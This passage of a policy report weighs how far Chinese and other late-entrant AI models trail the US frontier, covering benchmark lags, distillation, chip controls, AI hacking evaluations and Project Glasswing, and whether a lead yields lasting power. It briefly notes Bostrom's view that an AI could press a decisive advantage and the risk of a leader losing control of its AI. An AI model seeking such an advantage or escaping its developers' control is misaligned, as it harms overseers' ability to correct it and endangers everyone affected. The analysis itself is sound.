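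An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had a similar profile. CAISI (2025) found that in November 2025 it beat GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, 93% to 92%, but solved 40% of hacking tasks to GPT-5's 73.5%. Whether or not distillation explains these differences, a single estimate of the lag in months hides them. A government that wants a mathematics tutor could regard K3 as level with the frontier, but one that wants to find flaws in its own networks would have good reason to prefer an American model.

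Yet followers had recently gained ground in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, 2026) compared two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it was nearly seven months behind. In 2025, UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

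The lag in months was shrinking, but the capability gap widened because the frontier moved suddenly. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from November 2025 and February 2026, but in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen. UK AISI warned that its figures didn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps, and K3's failure at the highest level in July suggests that at least some of that ability was hard to copy.

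### Why a 3% gap can also be an eight-month gap

Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the American lead at 2.7% on a public leaderboard. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. A lag of several months is consistent with these figures, even though they suggest near-parity.

A percentage difference means little on a scale without a natural zero. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on the ECI, 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro's 159.4. OpenAI took eight and a half months to cover about the same distance, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Leaderboards often use ratings like those in chess. If the ratings are around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and the leader wins 56% of direct comparisons. This advantage is small but real, and it applies to whatever the leaderboard's users happen to ask.

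Gaps between scores also shrink as models approach a test's maximum. On GPQA, V4 Pro scores only six points below GPT-5.5 (90% against 96%) but makes two and a half times as many mistakes. For a company that wants to leave an AI agent unsupervised for a day, the error rate matters more than the score.

### Open models, Chinese models and secret models

Many of the best-known figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, but news reports often treat them as comparisons between China and the United States. This has made little difference for the past two years, because the best open models have mostly been Chinese. *How far behind are open models?* reports nearly the same results from July 2024 onwards when it includes only Chinese open models. Before that, the Chinese lag was noticeably longer, because Meta's Llama models were ahead of China's. American companies have since lost that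 lead. In December 2026 their best open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The open-model figure will become a worse guide to China if Chinese laboratories release less of their best work openly. It is also a poor guide to other late entrants, for which the ECI has only occasional scores. Mistral Medium 3, from the French company Mistral, came out in May 2025 with a score of about 135, roughly level with a Claude model from the previous October. It was 12 points behind o3 and more than four behind Alibaba's best model. Falcon-40B, which a state-backed institute in the Emirates released in 2023, was about 24 points behind GPT-4. These are too few data points to establish a trend, but they show that a country with an AI laboratory cannot assume its lag will be as short as China's seven months.

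Every public estimate also leaves out the models that developers keep private, which are the ones that matter in a race to automate research. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it four months later, so a lag counted from the announcement would be four months longer than one counted from the release. Epoch AI thinks its open-model estimate may understate the gap because leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

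### The nine-month projection

In late November 2026, news outlets reported that China's lag might soon grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months in his headline. The figure appears to come from an internal estimate that DeepSeek researchers made in October and The Information later reported. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, the researchers thought the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, from between three and six, if American companies stopped distillation completely. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) describes the same figures as DeepSeek's own lag, which may differ from China's.

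DeepSeek's researchers probably know better than outsiders how much their models depend on distillation. But their estimate assumes that distillation stops completely, which is unlikely. They also start from a gap well below CAISI's eight months, so they may have had easier tests in mind. If so, a nine-month gap by their measure could be more than a year by CAISI's.

Chip restrictions might also lengthen the lag. An American rule published in November requires a data centre outside the United States to have an export licence for American chips if it provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s. Insiders expect that if Moonshot loses all its foreign computing, the time between its top models could grow from six months to a year or more.

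Slower releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last. Suppose a company is three months behind on release day. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows from three months to nine between releases and averages six. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 15 months and averages nine. China's overall lag would grow less, because other Chinese companies would release models in between, but the rule could delay those models too. Z.ai has already postponed GLM-5.5 from November to the end of the year, and the release may slip further.

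### Has the lag grown or shrunk?

| Source | Followers measured | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | Open models, hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
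| UK AISI | Open models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka | Best open model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The rows measure the gap in different ways, so they don't form a single trend. For its 2026 figure of four months, for example, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score.

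China's lag clearly shrank from 14 months in May 2024 to 130 days in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The evidence since then is mixed. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap has grown on both public and private tests. But UK AISI found a shorter lag in hacking, and Raschka's release-day figures fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. A single revision to a score can change a lag by three months, so most of these changes are too small to mean much.

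The lag has probably held roughly steady since early 2025, at around three to six months on familiar public tests and closer to eight months on harder or unfamiliar ones. But the capability gap on the ECI roughly tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in early 2026 (90% confidence interval 7 to 11).

Followers look much better when the comparison includes price. A long run of UK AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro didn't get as far. A late entrant could run the cheaper model about 70 times for the same money. That helps on tasks where one success in many attempts is enough, but much less where the weaker model never succeeds.

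The record from 2023 to 2026 is a poor guide to what happens once AI does most AI research. In those years, Chinese laboratories could learn from American models and rent American chips abroad, and human researchers still did much of the work on both sides. tilmanr and Schaeffer point out that the current lag doesn't show how large the gap would be if American companies deliberately slowed down. It also doesn't show what would happen if American progress became several times faster.

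Lags are also measured late, because the length of a lead is known only once a follower matches the leader's ability. American models had reached the top level of the browser-hacking test by July 2026 but K3 had not, so the averages don't yet include that lead.

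## Whether a lead can be turned into lasting power

American laboratories lead Chinese ones by somewhere between three and eight months, and this lead gives the United States power only if it can use it before Chinese laboratories catch up. It could keep renewing the lead, or it could use it to gain an advantage that lasts after its rivals' models catch up, such as a disarmed opponent, a much larger economy or a world that relies on its technology.

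Conversion takes time, and some routes are much slower than others. These are rough estimates, starting from the day a laboratory has the capability.

| Route | First useful effect | Effect on the balance of power |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, and defence against it | Days to weeks | Months |
| New software for existing weapons and intelligence systems | Weeks to months | One to three years |
| New weapons in large numbers | One to three years | Three to ten years |
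| Faster economic growth | Months | Two to five years if output doubles every year, otherwise decades |
| Standards and markets | One to two years | Five years or more |

The figures for hacking are based on experience from 2026, and those for growth on a calculation below. The other figures are judgements about how long armies, factories and customers take to change. Today's lead is long enough for hacking and perhaps for some military software. A two-year lead would be long enough for more uses, but still too short for new weapons, growth or markets.

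### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that whether one project can gain a decisive lead depends mainly on how quickly AI climbs from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the climb takes days or weeks and competing projects are months apart, the first project will finish before the second starts. If it takes many years, several projects will probably be making it at once. If it takes months, either could happen. A project that finished alone could invent weapons and defences that nobody else had, and use them to stop its rivals. Bostrom thought an AI might press such an advantage harder than the United States did during its short nuclear monopoly, because it would have fewer of the doubts and internal divisions that restrain human governments.

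People who want their country to race usually argue that an AI lead would bring domination through economic growth. AI would automate most work, huge numbers of AI workers would speed up growth and invention, and the richer, more inventive country would become stronger militarily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept much of this but doubt that it leads to domination. Suppose AI passes through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the leader needs a wide gap, and arriving first won't help much against a rival a few months behind.

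A short lag can still put two countries on opposite sides of an important threshold, as it did in the browser-hacking test, where Kimi K3 never reached the final step. But the threshold for dominating a nuclear power is far higher, because a state with a few surviving missile submarines can still destroy its attacker's cities. The leading country would have to find nearly all of those submarines and be certain that it had.

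A rival could also steal the leader's model. On the five-level security scale that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three, and stopping a determined major state takes level five. They doubt that a company could reach even level four within months. A thief would still need chips to run the model, however. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. A thief with an eleventh of the compute could run roughly an eleventh as many copies. That would be a serious handicap in a contest between AI workforces, but a much smaller one in a cyberattack that needs only a few capable agents.

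An intelligence explosion would open the widest gap between the leader and its rivals, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it would also raise the risk of the leader losing control of its AI. A government that no longer controls its systems has no strategic advantage, however advanced they are. A leader that is far enough ahead could slow down to make its systems safer, but that would shrink its lead.

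They model the choice between racing and holding back as a game between two states. In the version that favours racing, a state gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. A state then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. They lower the score when both race to 1 because a mutual race is dangerous, and the score for racing alone to 3 because it may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

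That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because with the new numbers a state still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A government that sees any chance of its rival racing would therefore still race, unless its own restraint made the rival more likely to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that restraint would have this effect, and their case against racing relies on this at least as much as on their doubts about domination.

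### From the laboratory to the armed forces

Anthropic argues that a government with a new capability in autonomous targeting, hacking or drone swarms could deploy it "in weeks, not years". This is plausible for an update to drones that are already in service and built to take new software, but much less plausible for an army that still has to buy the drones, test them and train people to use them.

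Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describe slow American procurement, a military culture that resists change, and security agencies without early access to the newest models. They think China's policy of fusing civilian and military technology gives it a structural advantage here. If American forces took 18 months to field a new capability and Chinese forces took six, China would field it four months before the United States even with its laboratories eight months behind.

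Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies changed warfare, also think it unlikely that a country could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their reasoning as being that military strength mainly requires large numbers of the most important weapons, and that robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. AI could speed up weapons design long before it speeds up weapons production.

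Hacking avoids most of these delays because both the weapon and the target are software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a lead of four to seven months lets the leader's models handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as a rival's can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin. An attacker can also make a temporary lead last by leaving hidden access in a rival's power grid or telephone network, since the access keeps working until somebody finds it. However, success on AISI's undefended test networks doesn't establish that a model could break into a well-guarded network.

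### Sabotage by the state that is losing

A state that expects to be dominated has good reason to act before it happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for superintelligence, the theory goes, its rivals will sabotage the project covertly, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. They argue that no major power will make the attempt because each expects this response.

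If the theory is right, a decisive lead is hard to achieve because the leader becomes a more urgent target for rivals as it gets closer to one. Large data centres are also hard to hide and take years to build, which gives rivals plenty of warning.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this kind of deterrence seriously but find several weaknesses. The threat deters only rivals who believe it, and a single government that doesn't believe it could start a crisis. Sabotage may also be difficult. Even in wars between states with strong hacking forces, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, and a frontier project could use its own AI to find and fix security flaws. If the project became secure against hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten it only with missiles, and a threat to fire missiles at a nuclear power is either hard to believe or extremely dangerous. Deterrence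 would also weaken over time, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let a state train dangerous systems without the huge data centres that make easy targets.

The leader can't count on several undisturbed years, but rivals can't rely on sabotage to hold it back. Sabotage is also an option for very few late entrants. China could plausibly threaten American data centres, but the European Union is very unlikely to attack them.

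### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also become dominant without attacking anyone, simply by becoming most of the world economy. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) and presents his conclusions as tentative. Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, so two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Once AI and robots can do every kind of work, a country can invest its output in more workers, which then produce more output. Its growth rate could then keep rising, although Davidson notes that most economists don't expect such an acceleration. He illustrates it with the equation

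*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *k*·*Y*₀·*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. An economy on this path always grows at *k* times its current output, so a bigger economy grows faster.

Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and starts out growing at 6% a year, while everyone else trades as a single bloc and starts out growing at 4%. After ten years the leader has 69% of world output. Less than six years later it has 90%, and its economy is doubling about every nine months. The others' output has grown more than two and a half times by then, but they have become economically marginal.

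The same equation works against a leader that starts with less than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, so the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson thinks AI might first lift the American share above half, as industrialisation lifted Britain's. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would grow from a quarter to about 73%. He adds that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

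The time the leader needs to reach half of world output by itself can be calculated from growth rates. The times below assume that it starts with 25% and that the rest of the world grows at 3% a year.

| Leader's yearly growth | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 years | 50 years |
| 30% | 4.7 years | 14 years |
| 100% | 1.7 years | 5 years |

The last row is close to Davidson's own estimate that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI. Even at that speed, an eight-month lead would raise the leader's share only from 25% to 34%. A 24-month lead would raise it to 56%, just over the half the argument requires, and only if the boom started on the first day. A leader with a short lead would therefore also have to stop others from copying the technology for years afterwards.

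Davidson finds this the most convincing objection to his argument. To earn the most from AI, American companies would sell AI services to places that have the factories and workers it needs. An American system might, for example, show a German manufacturer how to convert its plant to build advanced robots. The robots, and much of the knowledge of how to make them, would then be in Germany. Washington could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and perhaps the market.

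A comment on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies with Kokotajlo's point that AI would speed up research much more than leaks and spying. That is a good answer to the argument that rivals could catch up through espionage, but a poor answer to the argument that they could catch up through trade, because the leader's own AI would be teaching the German factory at full speed.

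Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to block copying. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies, building on today's export controls, is the most likely to make that effort. Membership in the bloc would then matter more to a late entrant such as Europe than how many months behind it is. Members might still worry about the precedent, since a majority could later break away and outgrow the rest in the same way.

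Even a 90% share might not last. Davidson expects the others to catch up once the leader reaches the limits of what technology can do, unless by then it has taken resources they cannot get back. He means the resources of the solar system, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Taking them would make a lead permanent, but it would require an industry in space that nobody is close to having.

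### Power through adoption

Davidson's leader grows because AI spreads through its whole economy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that this kind of spread has decided the rise of great powers before. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country rises by adopting a general-purpose technology across many industries. The common belief is that it rises by dominating the newest industry. Ding thinks widespread adoption takes decades and a large number of ordinary engineers.

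Ding tests the idea on three industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead in the first because it used iron machinery widely and had many skilled mechanics, although France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through its factories. In the third, Japan won much of the market for consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding argues this was because American companies adopted computers more widely and American universities trained far more people to work with them.

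If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in building models will have little effect on national power, and a late entrant would do better to train engineers than to try to build the most advanced models. But the pattern rests on only three cases, and the countries differed in many ways besides their engineers. The United States in 1900 also had a huge domestic market and plenty of cheap resources.

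AI could spread faster than electricity did, however, because it can do some of the work of adoption. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records and can train the staff to use it, whereas people had to redesign factories around the electric motor. AI may also improve its own successors before most companies have adopted it, which no earlier technology did to a comparable degree. These differences could shorten the decades Ding describes to years, but probably not to months, because factories, hospitals and armies also have to replace equipment, change rules and persuade people.

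### Markets, standards and Anthropic's two scenarios

Control of markets is slower to win than a lead in models but might last longer. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, as saying the United States would be winning if 80% of the world used American technology and losing if 80% used Chinese technology. A country that has built its data centres around one supplier's chips and software can't replace them cheaply, so the supplier may keep its influence after its models are no longer the best.

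The companies with the best models don't necessarily win foreign markets. Kahl and Mitre warn that American companies concentrate on rich countries, which leaves much of Africa, Asia and Latin America to China's subsidised infrastructure and "good enough" AI. A ministry that wants to translate documents or sort tax returns doesn't need the strongest model, and may care more about price or running the system on its own machines.

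Anthropic's *2028* says the competition has no point after which one side has conclusively won, yet it considers a lead of 12 to 24 months enormously valuable. It describes four fronts and ranks model quality first. The others are adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability while AI changes the economy.

In its first scenario, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls and curbs distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so a breakthrough released that year reaches China only in 2029 or 2030. The lead attracts allies, customers and talented researchers, who help extend it. In the second scenario, Washington does nothing, and China stays only a few months behind. It adopts AI faster at home, sells cheap systems abroad and gains the advantage even though its models are slightly worse.

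Without a finish line, a two-year lead can't settle the contest by itself. The lead could last only through the cycle of allies, customers and talent, and Anthropic doesn't quantify the strength of that cycle. The second scenario also supports Ding more than Anthropic's ranking of the fronts, because the country with the weaker models gets ahead through adoption. Anthropic does acknowledge that the best models alone are not enough.

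Anthropic recommends that Washington tighten export controls and promote exports of American AI, and it would profit from both. Its figure of 12 to 24 months is a goal rather than a measurement, and is well above nearly every current estimate of the lag.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to make use of a temporary lead. It judged its model Mythos Preview so good at hacking that it kept the model from the public. On 7 April it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Cisco and Microsoft, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a model of similar ability. Anthropic expected another company to take six to 18 months to release one, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

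That estimate was in doubt within a month. At the end of April, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for an early version of Mythos Preview. The newer Mythos completed the attack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5's figure rose to three. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 tests and places the Mythos model released to partners seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

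Anthropic therefore led OpenAI only briefly, while the American lead over China lasted longer. OpenAI also restricted access to its models' full hacking abilities, so outsiders couldn't simply pay to use them. Kimi K3 was still well behind in July. In October the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, but those had improved since April, so the result doesn't show whether it had matched Mythos Preview.

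Defenders used the first weeks to look for flaws in their own software. By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By October the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

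A better model accounts for only part of this. Anthropic also offered partners up to $100 million in free use, so Epoch AI finds it unclear how much Mythos Preview improved the search for flaws, as opposed to their exploitation. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would let outsiders check.

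Repairs went much more slowly, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to these projects, and the maintainers had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By early November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings of all severities but only 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Nearly 12,000 of those findings and only 15 of the fixes had been added since September.

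VulnCheck sells its own security services, and its count leaves out a lot. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the public record covers only open-source projects, while companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products quietly. Some maintainers also patch flaws without announcing it. Still, Anthropic estimated in May that it was on course to uncover nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws. Finding the flaws took weeks. If all 217 recorded fixes were for flaws of that kind, repairing the rest at the same pace would take about ten years, far longer than the lead is likely to last.

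The repairs are lasting, but they give the United States little advantage over its rivals, because anyone who installs the latest version of Firefox is safer, including users in Beijing. The partners did gain cleaner code and several months of practice before their competitors, which may give them some advantage.

An intelligence agency could have gained more by using the flaws than by fixing them. Axios notes that the White House urged Anthropic in the spring not to widen access to Mythos Preview, citing national security. Anthropic points out that China could have used first access to such a model to penetrate American infrastructure further. Washington had the same opportunity. There is no public evidence that Washington used it, but a successful operation would not have left any.

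## What public money can buy for a late entrant

To compete at the frontier, a late entrant needs chips, data centres with enough electricity, researchers, data, know-how and customers. A government can spend money on all of them, but some will take much longer to get than others, and some sellers can refuse to sell.

| Input | What money can buy | Usual wait | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Imports where the law allows, otherwise a domestic industry | Months to two years for imports, 2.5 to 6.5 years for a new factory | The American, Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and a few suppliers |
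| Electricity and data centres | Almost everything, given land and a grid connection | 1.25 to 5.5 years | Grid operators, planners and local residents |
| Researchers | Salaries, equipment and university places | Months to hire, five to ten years to train | The researchers, and governments that restrict travel |
| Data | Licences, expert-written examples and public records | Weeks to a year | Publishers, privacy regulators and other governments |
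| Know-how | Experienced teams, licences and practice | One to three years | Rival laboratories, and governments that block takeovers |
| Customers | State contracts and subsidised use | Months for public offices, years for companies | Anyone outside the government's control |

Sytsma took the waits for chip factories and data centres from construction schedules. The others are rough estimates.

### Chips and data centres

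A government on good terms with Washington can order the best chips, but it joins a long queue. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that by the end of September Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, including computing capacity and energy. Renting doesn't avoid the wait, since Amazon's cloud business says it is sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). A state could outbid other buyers, but until chipmakers expand their factories, much of the extra money would only raise prices.

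China's main obstacle is export controls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, while Chinese companies would need millions to come close to matching the largest American cloud companies. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China, so public support for a domestic industry can produce results. But a new chip factory takes years to build even for a company that can buy ASML's machines, and a country that can't buy them has to develop its own.

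Data centres are easier to buy, but the largest training runs keep growing while they are being built. If the compute in those runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow about 7.5-fold during the shortest construction time in the table and 125-fold in three years. A centre designed for today's largest run would then be far too small for the frontier when it opened.

Even the richest companies have to wait for capacity. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering it, and Meta won't start leasing its new centres in Texas and Louisiana until 2028 and 2029. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

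Some late entrants could build data centres faster than the United States. China generates twice as much electricity, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, while some American states are resisting new data centres because residents worry about the cost of living, jobs and the environment. A government can also speed up construction at little cost by approving permits and grid connections quickly.

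### Researchers, data and know-how

Researchers are cheap compared with chips. A thousand of them at $2 million a year each would cost $2 billion, between 2% and 3% of what OpenAI spends in a year at its latest rate. The difficulty is recruiting them, since few good researchers will join a laboratory that can't give them enough compute.

The United States may no longer attract as many AI researchers as it once did. The number of AI scholars moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Chinese organisations now have 37% of the world's top AI researchers and American ones have 32%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. China can therefore recruit many of the researchers it needs at home. Europe may be able to hire people who would once have gone to California, but only if it has chips for them to use.

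Laboratories can buy data quickly. Mercor, a company that finds experts to help train AI models, reached a valuation of $10 billion in October 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A state also holds health records, court judgments and other material that companies can't easily buy. It could open these to a national laboratory, though privacy law and public opinion would limit this. Foreign data may be harder to get. By 2024, governments in East Asia and the Pacific had adopted 77 measures to keep data within their borders, and those in Europe and Central Asia had adopted 66, according to the report's policy chapter.

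Know-how is harder to buy because much of it belongs to teams. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, which makes AI coding software, and paid $2.4 billion to license some of its technology. A state-backed company could make similar deals if the sellers and their governments agreed.

A new team also has to learn from its own training runs. If each run takes three months, and the team needs another three to study the results and prepare the next, four generations of models will take two years. Extra chips would let the team try more ideas at once, but it would still have to learn from each generation before training the next.

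### Customers

Governments are large potential customers that have so far bought little AI. European governments awarded about $3.7 billion of AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, by Stanford HAI's count. Anthropic now earns that much in less than three weeks. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants over the same period.

A late entrant could give its laboratory a reliable income by signing long contracts to supply schools, tax offices and the armed forces. Those users would also generate feedback that a developer can't get from bought data. But officials might not use the licences a ministry buys for them. Companies that compete abroad would resist having to use a weaker domestic model, and foreign customers can buy from the leader.

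### How large is the bill?

In 2026 Amazon plans to invest about $220 billion in equipment and buildings, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. The total, $720 billion to $740 billion, is nearly three times what they spent two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Some of this money is for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and some of the data centres are outside the United States. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

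Private investors also favour the United States. In 2025 they put $285.9 billion into American AI companies, $20.9 billion into European ones and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, Stanford HAI reports. Adding these sums to the technology companies' spending would count some money twice, because a laboratory may raise money from investors and pay it to a cloud company, which then buys chips.

The private figures understate China's effort. Government guidance funds, which invest for profit and for the state's strategic aims, put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is less than private investors put into American AI companies in 2025 alone. The Council on Foreign Relations gives an estimate of $900 billion for Chinese government spending on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over a decade. Even if all of it had gone to AI, it would have averaged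 $90 billion a year, about an eighth of what the four American companies are spending in 2026.

A late entrant may not need to match all of this. At third-quarter rates, Anthropic's adjusted costs are about $58 billion a year and OpenAI's about $84 billion, including the cost of serving customers. The table compares the cost of one such laboratory with that of matching the four technology companies, using round figures for each economy at market exchange rates.

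| Economy | GDP | Matching $730bn a year | Running one frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $31tn | 2.4% of GDP | 0.2–0.3% |
| European Union | $22tn | 3.3% | 0.3–0.4% |
| China | $20tn | 3.7% | 0.3–0.4% |
| United Kingdom | $4tn | 18% | 1.5–2.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | $0.6tn | 122% | 10–14% |

The European Union could afford a frontier laboratory for less than a fifth of what its members spend on defence. Matching the whole American build-out would cost more than their defence budgets. The EU has raised money on this scale before, when it agreed in 2020 to borrow up to €750 billion for its pandemic recovery fund, but it spread the spending over about six years. Britain could pay for a laboratory only by making it one of the largest items in its budget, and the Emirates would need partners.

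A government would also have to keep paying to replace hardware. In the third quarter, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to last six years. Frontier developers may want to replace their chips sooner.

### How the burden grows with the income gap

The cost of matching a leader depends on how much the leader spends and how much larger its economy is:

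late entrant's burden = leader's spending as a share of its GDP × (leader's GDP ÷ late entrant's GDP)

If the leader spends 2% of its GDP and its economy is 1.5 times as large as the late entrant's, the late entrant has to spend 3% of its own GDP to match it. If the leader's economy is five times as large, the late entrant has to spend 10%. If it is 100 times as large, the late entrant would have to spend twice its entire output.

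In a contest between countries, the ratio has to compare total output. At market exchange rates, the average American produces about six times as much as the average Chinese person, but the American economy is only about one and a half times as large as China's. China's burden is therefore much lighter than its income per head suggests.

The rule assumes that both countries get the same amount for their money. If export controls force a country to pay twice as much for each calculation, a 3% burden becomes 6%. Cheap construction and electricity would lower the burden. A late entrant that matches the leader's yearly spending still lacks the data centres the leader has already built, though the chips in them lose value quickly.

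Taxpayers wouldn't have to pay for the whole build-out. Private investors might pay for data centres that can earn rent, leaving the state to fund the unprofitable parts. But a late entrant with few customers would probably need public money to cover a larger share of the cost than in the United States, where companies fund most of the build-out through sales, share issues and borrowing.

### What a tenfold shortage of compute means

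If a late entrant has a tenth of the leader's training compute and both grow at the same rate, the lag from the shortage alone is

lag in years = ln(10)/ln(yearly growth).

Epoch AI's figures, updated in November 2026, still put the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year, which gives a lag of 1.43 years, or about 17 months. The 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold growth gives a lag of 15 to 20 months.

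| Yearly growth in the leader's training compute | Lag from a tenfold shortage | How much the late entrant must multiply its compute to draw level in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 months | 156 times |
| 4-fold | 20 months | 640 times |
| 5-fold | 17 months | 1,250 times |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2,160 times |

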